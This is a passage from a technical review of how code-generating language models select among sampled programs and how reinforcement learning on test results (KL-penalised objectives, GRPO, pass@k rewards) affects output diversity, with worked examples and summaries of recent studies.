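| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

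When the pairs came from the same benchmark, the internal signal did better than log-probability in two cases out of eight and worse in five. With synthetic pairs, it did better in five and worse in one. One would expect this pattern if the signal learned from benchmark pairs partly reflected whether a program was a reference solution. Most of the differences are small, and Ribeiro and Devanbu report that few were statistically significant. For example, Mistral's lead of 3.3 points over random choice on HumanEval amounts to four tasks. Models of this size may well contain some information about correctness beyond their output probabilities, but the evidence is much weaker than the first experiment suggests.

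Asking the models to judge the programs worked worse. For all four models on HumanEval, ranking programs by the model's own rating, or by its answer to whether each program was correct, gave a lower pass rate than choosing at random.

The researchers also drew a single program at a temperature of 0.2, which favours probable tokens. With this approach, Qwen2.5-Coder passed 85.1% of the HumanEval tasks, as many as with the best method of ranking ten more varied programs. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder passed 11.4%, more than with any ranking method. Mistral did slightly worse on HumanEval at the low temperature than with a random choice from the ten. Favouring probable tokens therefore helps some models, and a ranking method should have to beat this approach, which requires generating only one program instead of ten.

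### Are correct programs closer to human ones?

If correct programs resembled human code more closely than incorrect ones, then favoring programs that are typical of human code could also help to find correct ones. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) measured how similar six models' programs were to human solutions on 1,651 contest problems. They used CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines overlap in words, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. Each program's score was its highest similarity to any reference solution, and problems had up to 250 references per language.

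Stronger models wrote programs that were closer to human code. In Python, GPT-4.1 mini passed 70% of the tests on average and had a similarity of 0.58, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 36% and had a similarity of 0.43. This comparison between models doesn't establish that a model's correct programs are closer to human code than its incorrect programs for the same task. For Codex, textual overlap did not clearly separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

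Similarity also fell with difficulty, from 0.61 on the easiest Python problems to 0.28 on the hardest. But the difficulty levels are based on the size and complexity of the human solutions, and two long programs have more ways to differ than two short ones.

None of these figures measures typicality. A program that closely matches one unusual solution out of 250 and a program that matches the solution most people wrote both get high scores. To test whether typical programs are more often correct, a researcher would have to count how many human solutions use each approach, then compare the pass rates of common and rare approaches for the same model and task.

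### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If most of a model's samples for the even-positions task numbered positions starting from one, grouping would return their shared wrong answer of 1 for the example list. More samples would only make that answer look more certain.

Agreement is most useful when programs fail independently. If each program fails on 20% of inputs and the failures are unrelated, a majority vote of three fails on 10.4% and a vote of five on 5.8%. If all the programs fail on the same inputs, the vote still fails on 20%.

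Two programs can fail on the same input even when neither influenced the other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every program handles half of all inputs correctly and has a 40% chance of failing on each of the others. Each program then fails on 20% of inputs overall, but two programs both fail on 8%, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for software written by separate human teams.

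Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often programs written by language models fail the same tests. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 problems from PROBE, and the researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average if their failures are independent. Two programs that each fail four of ten tests should therefore share an average of 1.6 failures. The researchers found significantly more shared failures than this in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases.

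The mean excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude from this that failures align more closely on difficult inputs, but most of the rise comes from the larger number of tests, about 21 for edge cases compared with ten for ordinary inputs. Their statistic equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the correlations are roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

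They also simulated majority votes. The average probability of passing every test rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. A vote of five achieved 44% of the improvement possible if programs failed independently, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even when a prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Mixing models therefore adds variety and makes errors less alike, but the most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.97, while the best single model, GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.98.

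Manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs revealed shared mistakes. On one problem, many programs repeated a step K times instead of using a direct formula, so they failed on the same large inputs. On another, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of considering overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Programs with the same misunderstanding can therefore appear to fail for different reasons.

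These votes count only whether a program passes or fails, which makes them stricter than grouping by output. Suppose 8 of 20 programs are correct and the other 12 return six different wrong answers, two programs for each. Most programs fail the test, but grouping still selects the correct ones because they form the largest group. Grouping fails only when more programs agree on one wrong answer than on the right one, and the study doesn't report how often that happened.

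Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) examined temperature and language in more detail, though on only three tasks, in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They generated programs with 14 models at up to five temperatures in C, C++, Java and Pascal. Their measure is the failure rate of single programs divided by the failure rate of pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs do. This standard is generous because a user who sees two different outputs still has to find out which is right.

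Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made failures overlap less on two tasks, where the ratio peaked at 3.5 and 4.7, but on one of them the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. Combining languages sometimes had a much larger effect. On one task, pairs of a C++ and a Java program failed 44,378 times less often than single programs, more than the factor of 20,000 expected if their failures were independent. But at least three-quarters of the programs in that pool passed every test, so the figure depends on a few rare faults. The small effect of language that Nogueira and colleagues found across 224 problems is a better guide to what to expect in general.

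Pairs of one human and one model program often did better than pairs from either source alone, which suggests that people and models make mistakes on different inputs. The third task, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial in a fixed layout, is an extreme case. On this task, 74% of the human programs in the pool passed every test. Among programs by commercial models that passed at least one test, only 12% passed them all. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models failed to reproduce the exact output format. If the programs made the same formatting mistake, grouping them by output would have selected a program with that mistake. Changing the temperature didn't help either, as the ratio on this task stayed at about 1.15 at every temperature tested.

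## What should rewarding passed tests do to the choice, in theory?

Unlike the selection methods in the previous section, training on test results changes the model's probabilities, making programs that pass more likely. When several different programs pass, which one gains the most probability depends, in theory, on how the training works.

Suppose that, for a given task, a model writes a common correct program with probability 0.30 and a rare correct program with probability 0.03. The remaining 0.67 is the probability that it writes a program that fails. The tests are perfect, so each correct program earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect one earns 0. The pass rate, J, is 0.33, and the odds of the common program against the rare one are 10 to 1.

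### With a penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability of program y under the model in training and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence.

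*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best possible distribution. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the calculation includes a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

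where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, the exponential is e², or about 7.39, for a program that passes and 1 for a program that fails. The three probabilities become 2.22, 0.22 and 0.67 before division by their sum, and 0.71, 0.07 and 0.22 after it.

The odds between the correct programs are still 10 to 1, because both have the same reward and so the same exponential factor. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds for any β. A smaller β only takes more probability away from the failing programs. As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0.91, 0.09 and 0, the same as if we sampled from the reference model and discarded every failure. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) proves that, of all distributions that always pass, this one is closest to the reference model.

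Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the newly trained one. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses these repeated rounds and finds that, at the optimum, outputs with equal reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model. In the example, a second round at β = 0.5 would raise the pass rate from 78% to 96% and leave the odds at 10 to 1.

At this optimum, the rare program is more than twice as likely as before training, so the chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples rises from 26% to 52%.

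This result holds only if the rewards are exactly equal. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The rare program in the example would need a reward β log 10 higher to become as likely as the common one. That is 1.15 at β = 0.5, more than the whole reward for passing, but only 0.0023 at β = 0.001. So with a weak penalty, even a slight bonus for speed or style would determine which program the model writes.

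### Without the penalty

Some developers set β to zero. The average reward then equals the pass rate, regardless of how the model divides probability among the passing programs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a model that always writes the same correct program and a model that writes all correct programs equally often both maximise this reward. Which of these models results depends on the path training takes.

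The simplest path to analyse is exact gradient ascent on a softmax. Each program has its own adjustable number, its logit z, and its probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all programs. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the pass rate, which is

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where rᵢ is the program's reward. For the common program this is 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.201, and for the rare one it is 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.0201. Both programs have the same reward, but the common one gets ten times the increase because its own probability multiplies the update.

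The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, and it grows at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives a version of this formula for any rewards. In the example, the rate is 0.27 × 0.67 = 0.181, so one step of size 1 multiplies the odds by e^0.181, or 1.20, and raises them from 10 to about 12. The common program now has probability 0.39 and the rare one 0.033.

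The widening slows as J approaches 1 because it is driven by how much a passing program's reward exceeds the model's average reward. This margin is 1 − J, which is close to zero once nearly every program passes. The table compares the two kinds of training at equal pass rates, treating the failing programs as a single entry and assuming small steps.

| Pass rate | Rare program, optimum with penalty | Odds | Rare program, gradient ascent without penalty | Odds |
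|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (start) | 3.0% | 10 | 3.0% | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 10 | 3.4% | 14 |
| 90% | 8.2% | 10 | 2.2% | 39 |
| 99% | 9.0% | 10 | 0.8% | 128 |

Without the penalty, the rare program's probability rises slightly at first, while the failing programs lose most of theirs, and later falls below its starting point. Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes more than five times as much training as raising it from 33% to 90%, so a developer who stops at 90% would avoid most of the widening.

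When two programs earn equal rewards, the log-odds between them grow more slowly as successful training shrinks 1 − J. In the example, the odds eventually grow only with the square root of training time. They have no upper limit, so the rare program would disappear in an infinitely long run, but a real run may stop long before then. Sinha and colleagues make too strong a claim for this case when they describe the log-odds as growing linearly, which would make the odds grow exponentially, and call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable.

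The penalty doesn't prevent the odds from widening early in training. The model and the reference model are identical at the start, so a small change in the probabilities has almost no effect on the KL divergence. The first gradient step is the same with or without the penalty, and the odds go to 12 in both cases. The penalty pulls them back towards 10 later if training runs long enough, so a short run can end with wider odds than the optimum of the objective it was trained on.

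### Learning from eight samples

Real training draws a small group of programs for each task and runs the tests on those, because it cannot compute the exact gradient over all possible programs. In the example, a group of eight lacks the rare program 78% of the time (0.97⁸) and the common program 6% of the time.

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each sample an advantage, which is positive if the sample did better than its group and negative if it did worse:

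Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If three of eight programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the tests contribute nothing to the update.

Suppose the three passing programs are all copies of the common one. Averaged over the group, the update raises the common program's logit by 0.48 and lowers the failing programs' logits by the same amount. The rare program isn't in the group, so its logit doesn't change, and the odds of the common program over the rare one rise from 10 to about 16. The rare program's probability still rises slightly, from 0.030 to 0.032, because the failing programs lose so much. Once the common program is more probable than all the failing programs together, each update from a group without the rare program lowers the rare program's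 probability.

These misses alone don't put the rare program at a disadvantage, because it gets as much credit as any other passing sample when it appears, and the updates average out to the exact gradient, apart from the division by the standard deviation. But random sampling can give one program a small lead, which training then amplifies. Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax with three correct outputs and found that GRPO settled on one arbitrary output even when all outputs started equally likely. This confirms the mathematics, but doesn't show that a language model behaves the same way.

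They also argue that a program whose probability is far below one over the group size cannot recover, because the model almost never samples it. Whether this is true depends on how often the task comes up in training. A program with a probability of 0.001 has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 100 groups of eight. If the training data contains each task only a few times, the program will probably never appear.

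Even with a penalty, failing to sample a program can change the optimum. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses training in which a correct output has an estimated reward of zero until it is sampled. If the eight samples in the example include the common program but not the rare one, the rare program counts as a failure in the formula. With β = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.76 for the common program, 0.01 for the rare one and 0.23 for failing programs, so the odds of the common program over the rare one are 74 to 1. The odds stay at 10 to 1 only if training finds both programs.

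### What the penalty does inside GRPO

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, with weight β. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised version in which each round finds the best possible distribution for the current advantages. After each round, a program's probability is its reference probability times exp(A/β), divided by a normalising constant. The advantage A depends only on whether the program passes and on the previous round's pass rate. All passing programs therefore get the same factor in each round, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the reference model.

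The pass rate does rise quickly. At a pass rate of 33%, dividing by the standard deviation widens the reward gap between passing and failing from 1 to 2.13. With β = 0.5, the pass rate reaches 97% in the first round, compared with 78% for the unscaled reward. Mroueh proves that the pass rate settles at a fixed point above its starting value.

This analysis leaves out GRPO's clipping, which stops a sample from contributing once its probability has risen by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, the common program could rise from 0.30 to 0.36 and the rare one from 0.030 to 0.036. If both were in the group and reached their limits, the common program would still be 10 times as likely as the rare one. But the exact gradient step described earlier would take the common program to 0.39, past its limit, and the rare one only to 0.033. Any further updates on the same samples would then raise only the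 rare program's probability.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses this reasoning to explain why several updates per group can help rare solutions. It argues that the GRPO objective itself does not favour probable solutions, and attributes the bias observed in theorem proving to the optimiser. The softmax calculation suggests one way the optimiser could cause this bias, since gradient ascent moves probable programs faster even when their rewards are equal.

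### Crediting only the sole success

A developer who plans to draw k programs and keep one that passes could reward the group as a whole, with 1 if any program passes and 0 otherwise. But if every sample received the group's reward, a failing program would get credit for appearing next to a passing one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this hitchhiking. The leave-one-out advantage avoids it by comparing the group's result with what it would have been without the sample:

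Aᵢ = max(all rewards in the group) − max(all rewards except rᵢ).

A sample's credit is 1 if it is the only one in its group that passes, and 0 otherwise. If three programs in the group pass, none of them gets credit, because the group would still have succeeded if any one of them had failed.

This rule doesn't favour the rare program. In a group of eight, a passing sample gets credit only if the other seven all fail, which happens 6% of the time (0.67⁷) whether the sample is the common program or the rare one. A rare program gets no credit if a common one appears in the same group.

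*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, for a single task, the exact pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − J)^(k−1). With k = 8 and a pass rate J of 0.33, the multiplier is 0.48. A step of size 1 then raises the odds from 10 to 10.9, compared with 12 under the ordinary gradient, but it also raises the pass rate by less.

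They also show that GRPO without the penalty or clipping effectively maximises 2 arcsin √J when the groups are large. This goal, pass@k and the plain reward all depend on the programs only through J, so on a single task, with small exact steps, all three follow the same path at different speeds. When the pass rate reaches 90%, the odds are 39 to 1 under each. Le Bronnec and colleagues note that rewards based on pass@k have the same optimum as the ordinary reward, and that neither explicitly encourages different implementations.

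Pass@8 training is far slower than training with the ordinary reward on easy tasks. At a pass rate of 90%, the pass@8 multiplier is 0.0000008, so training has practically stopped, while the ordinary reward would continue to widen the odds. Pass@8 training gives more weight than the ordinary reward to tasks with a pass rate below about 26% and less to all others. It can preserve alternatives on easy tasks because it barely trains on them.

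Giving a program credit only when it is the sole success in its group also wastes many samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) draws a larger group and averages the credit over every subset of size k. If three of eight samples pass and k = 4, each passing program is the only success in 10 of the 70 possible subsets, so its advantage is 1/7. Averaging makes the training signal less noisy but still gives common and rare passing programs the same credit.

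### What different papers call mode collapse

Two of the theoretical papers use the same formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they mean different things by "mode collapse", so their conclusions seem to contradict each other. GX-Chen and colleagues write in their title that this training is "designed to mode collapse", while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

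GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The probabilities in the example, 0.71 and 0.07, don't meet that definition, although training did not increase the ratio between them. In the revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they write that common settings tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region. When rewards are equal, that happens only if the reference model was already concentrated there.

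*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a much weaker standard, under which a distribution has avoided collapse if every output keeps a probability above zero. A distribution could meet this standard even if it gave a program a probability of one in a billion, and users would almost never see that program.

Gai and colleagues call it "reinforcement bias" when probable correct outputs gain more probability than improbable ones. In the example, the common program gains 0.41 and the rare one 0.04. They treat this as a cause of lost diversity, but when both rewards are known, the gains are in the same 10-to-1 proportion as the starting probabilities. Diversity therefore does not change by their own measure, which depends only on how the correct outputs share their total probability. Their argument about missed samples is much stronger, because a miss changes the correct outputs'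 relative probabilities.

Sinha and colleagues claim that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. This fairly describes training, during which the odds can widen before the penalty pulls them back, but not the optimum, where the odds stay at 10 for any β above zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) covers another kind of collapse, in which the total probability of bad outputs goes to 0 or 1 when the verifier makes mistakes. A KL penalty makes this total settle between 0 and 1. This result applies to the choice between correct and incorrect programs, not to the odds between two correct ones.

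Most of these papers propose giving extra reward to improbable correct outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues add exactly enough to cancel the reference odds. In the example, the rare program would earn 2.15 instead of 1, and the optimum would give probability 0.43 to each correct program and 0.13 to the failures. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the output's current probability, so outputs with equal rewards end up with equal shares. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven shares among the correct outputs, and prove that an even split is the safest choice if some correct outputs might later stop working and it is unknown which.

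An even split is not always desirable for code. A developer who asks for one Fibonacci program would rather have the two-variable loop every time than naive recursion half the time.

### When programs share parameters

The softmax calculation assumes that each program has its own logit, so rewarding one program affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to one. But a language model generates every program from the same parameters, and programs that begin alike share the probabilities of their first tokens, so rewarding a memoised recursion also makes the model more likely to begin writing other recursive programs.

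Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this effect as a coupling between outputs. For each output, they compute the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make it more probable. Rewarding one output raises the probability of another if their directions point the same way, and lowers it if they point in opposite ways. Among correct solutions to maths problems by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, those that used the same method were much more positively coupled than those that used different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. This suggests that solutions sharing a method gain and lose probability together, although the experiment did not include code.

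Coupling could slow the widening or speed it up. If, in the example, half of each correct program's logit increase carried over to the other and the failures were unaffected, the first exact step would take the odds to 10.9 instead of 12. With a negative coupling, rewarding the common program would directly push down the rare one, even in groups where the rare one never appeared.

What counts as a program also matters. The 0.03 in the example could be the total probability of thousands of texts that use the same kind of algorithm, each far too improbable to appear twice. Training can teach the model such a family only because rewarding one text also makes similar ones more likely. Lochab and colleagues deal with this by treating all solutions that use the same strategy as a single entry. That is reasonable if the solutions' probabilities rise and fall together, but rewarding one may also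 make failing programs that use the same method more likely.

Families also differ in how often their programs pass, which the equal-reward result doesn't cover. Suppose 90% of a model's loops and 70% of its recursive programs pass, and training can only shift probability between the two families, not fix the failures within them. The average rewards then differ by 0.2. The optimum multiplies the odds in favour of loops by about 1.5 when β = 0.5, and by almost 500 million when β = 0.01. Huang, Xu and Li prove more generally that a large enough reward gap relative to β puts nearly all the probability on one strategy, despite the penalty. An unusual algorithm that the model often gets wrong could disappear this way, even though its correct versions get the full reward.

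Huang, Xu and Li also prove that GRPO and two related algorithms eventually concentrate on a single strategy with high probability. The proof covers training without a penalty and assumes particular relationships between the learning rate, the clipping limit and the length of the outputs. It gives a reason to expect concentration in long runs, but it doesn't predict how concentrated a given code model will become before its developers stop training.

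Different tasks also share parameters. Pass@k training and ordinary training push the model in the same direction on each task, but they weight the tasks differently. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that their updates, combined across tasks, can therefore conflict, so that raising pass@k lowers pass@1. Similarly, rewarding a loop on one task could make loops more likely on another where the model used to write recursion. The single-task formulas omit this effect, and its size can only be measured by experiments on trained models.

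## What has training on test results done to the choice in practice?

Le Bronnec and colleagues measured how training on test results changed the variety of programs from three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model separately on three sets of Python tasks: MBPP (short exercises), Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt (both competitive-programming problems). They sampled 200 programs for each of 915 test tasks and compared them with the starting model's programs for the same task. Across the three models, this gave 2,745 comparisons for each kind of reward.

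| Reward | JPlag diversity rose | JPlag diversity fell | Mean change in JPlag diversity | Mean change in pass@1 | Mean change in pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every passing program | 36.1% | 57.2% | −0.046 | +9.5 points | +10.6 points |
| Success of a group of ten | 66.9% | 32.4% | +0.123 | +4.5 points | +12.4 points |
| Success of ten, averaged over subsets of a larger group | 60.0% | 38.9% | +0.083 | +7.2 points | +15.5 points |

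Rewarding every passing program usually made the output slightly less varied. The published averages imply that the starting models had a JPlag diversity of about 0.43, so a fall of 0.046 is roughly a tenth. Pass@1 rose from about 40% to 50%. In the softmax example, raising the pass rate from 33% to 50% increased the odds between the two correct programs only from 10 to 14, so a small loss of variety is unsurprising. The Vendi score, which uses code embeddings, fell more often, in 65.3% of comparisons. More than half of the comparisons come from MBPP, so the totals mostly describe short exercises.

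These figures include failing programs, which tend to be more varied. After training on every passing program, Qwen3-8B had a JPlag diversity of 0.337 over all its TACO-Cobalt programs and 0.263 over the passing ones. Fewer failures alone might explain an average fall of 0.046. Le Bronnec and colleagues report the diversity of passing programs only for the trained models, so we can't tell from their results whether the passing programs became more alike during training.

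The kind of reward affects how varied the passing programs are. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, they were more varied after training that rewarded group success than after training that rewarded every passing program. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, their JPlag diversity was 0.477 with the group reward and 0.275 with the other.

On a single task, the two rewards should move the odds along the same path, so the difference probably comes partly from how little the group reward trains on easy tasks. The group reward also raised pass@1 by less, and lowered it in 29.6% of comparisons. But slower training can't explain why variety rose above its starting level. The size of this rise is uncertain, because the averages for each model and benchmark imply about 0.08 instead of the published 0.123. Some of the difference between the rewards could also come from group size, because Le Bronnec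 and colleagues drew 32 programs per task for most of their training but only ten for the plain group reward.

### Rare proofs in a setting with a perfect checker

An average over all programs doesn't show which of them gained probability. A study by He and colleagues checked this directly for mathematical proofs in Lean, a system that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. They took a model that could already prove some theorems and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 more, drawing 32 attempts per theorem. Training greatly improved pass@k for k from 1 to 16. With up to 512 attempts per theorem, however, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original model.

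To find out why, the researchers ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the starting model. They then checked whether training had raised the probability of each correct proof. Training was much more likely to raise the probability of correct proofs near the top of the ranking, and it almost never did so for those at the bottom.

The softmax calculation predicts this pattern for training without a strong penalty. One weakness of the test is that long proofs tend to rank low by total probability, so training may have neglected long proofs as much as unusual ones.

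He and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the reward for a correct proof according to its rank:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

where G is the number of attempts and the most probable attempt has rank 0. The most probable proof thus earns 0.75 if it is correct, the least probable earns almost 1, and an incorrect attempt still earns nothing. They call this the unlikeliness reward. With it, training favoured the improbable proofs, and success at large numbers of attempts improved substantially, at a small cost to pass@1 and pass@2.

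The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved as it worked through them once, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update per batch | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong as standard GRPO's. He and colleagues report that the stronger penalty helped prevent losses at large numbers of attempts but was not enough by itself. The table still doesn't show how much of the gain over standard GRPO came from the unlikeliness reward. Repeating each update achieved nearly as much, though it made training considerably slower.

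The bias should carry over to code, because GRPO works the same way on proofs and programs. The unlikeliness reward is a riskier remedy for code, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, whereas any proof that Lean accepts is valid. If a rare passing program is something like the rounded Fibonacci formula, the reward would favor it over an ordinary loop. A rare correct program can also be worse than a common one in ways that matter to users, such as speed or readability, while someone who only needs a theorem proved can accept any valid proof.

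The loss at many attempts may also be smaller for code. In Le Bronnec and colleagues' experiments, rewarding every passing program raised pass@100 by more than ten points on average and lowered it in only 5.6% of comparisons. The experiments used at most 200 programs per task, so a loss at 512 attempts is still possible.

### A minority format can take over

For most models, nobody outside the developer knows what the training corpus contained. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included solutions to maths word problems in three recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains them in ordinary language. They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward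 of 1 for the right final answer. They mainly used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

With every mixture, the model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in one format. A 150-million-parameter model with all three formats in its mixture did so within the first pass through the training problems, and its pass@1 rose most at the same time. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

Training sometimes settled on a format that was initially less common. In one mixture, a model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. A less common format can grow from the first step if it is more reliable, because gradient ascent favours a format in proportion to its share times the amount by which its pass rate exceeds the model's average. Suppose that 40% of the solutions in the minority format are right,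 20% of those in the majority format are right, and the remaining 10% of outputs are always wrong. The average pass rate is then 23.6%. The minority format gets 0.28 × (0.40 − 0.236), or about +0.046, and the majority format gets 0.62 × (0.20 − 0.236), or about −0.022.

In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model converged on the format that was most accurate before feedback training. But when they repeated the OpenMathInstruct1 data eight times in the original corpus instead of four, the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though it began with a similar split between formats and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate initially. Its accuracy ended up lower than in the run with four repetitions and fell further near the end of training. Neither the initial shares nor the initial accuracies predict this. Perhaps the extra repetition let the model improve faster in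 OpenMathInstruct1, so that this format overtook TinyGSM early on.

Model size also mattered. A one-billion-parameter model that started with the same three formats converged on ordinary language, although that was initially its least common format. The researchers suggest that the larger model was better at reaching correct answers without code.

Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some solutions in ordinary language. Pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 no longer fell. This fits the theory and suggests that some of the loss of variety under the weaker penalty did not improve accuracy.

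The formats differ in accuracy, so what happened to them is weak evidence about programs with equal rewards. A smaller observation from Zhao and colleagues is closer to that case. They trained one model only on TinyGSM, whose solutions are Python functions that begin with a description in quotation marks. At first the model mixed two kinds of quotation mark, and during training it settled on one. Python treats both the same, so the reward could not have favoured either directly, though one kind may have appeared more often in solutions that were better for other reasons. Even so, the result resembles Lochab and colleagues' softmax experiment, in which GRPO settled on one of several equally good outputs.

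These models are very small by current standards, and they solved word problems instead of programming tasks. The most useful finding for code is that a model's default solution before feedback training doesn't reliably predict its default afterwards.

### Which stage removes the most variety?

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before training on test results, so a finished model may have lost its variety before that training began. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity separately for each stage in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after every stage.

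The models come in three lines. The Think line learned by imitation from about 2.3 million examples that included reasoning written by two other models, then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the Think line as it was after the imitation stage. It learned from about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources, then went through the same two later stages. The RL-Zero line went through only the reinforcement learning stage.

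Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per task at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the written reasoning before comparing them. The table covers only programs that passed the MBPP tests. The first measure is the mean distance between code embeddings, and the second is the mean share of small syntax-tree fragments that two programs do not have in common.

| Model | Programs that passed | Embedding distance | Syntax-tree distance |
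|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19% | 0.310 | 0.927 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 0.124 | 0.533 |
| Think, after preference training | 39% | 0.162 | 0.611 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 44% | 0.130 | 0.590 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 0.179 | 0.683 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 33% | 0.118 | 0.777 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 38% | 0.118 | 0.693 |
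| RL-Zero with code rewards | 25% | 0.249 | 0.889 |

Diversity fell by far the most when the base model learned to imitate two other models. The embedding distance fell by 0.186 at that stage, compared with 0.032 during the Think line's reinforcement learning and nothing during the Instruct line's. The syntax-tree measure fell by 0.394, 0.021 and 0.084, respectively. During the Instruct line's preference stage, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

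Imitation does not always narrow the output. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning. Its output became more varied when it learned from more sources, with the embedding distance rising from 0.124 to 0.179. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter at least as much as the method, and advise developers who value variety to avoid imitating only one or two teachers. But unlike the Think examples, the Instruct examples also contained other kinds of task and no reasoning, so comparing the two lines can't isolate the effect of using more varied sources.

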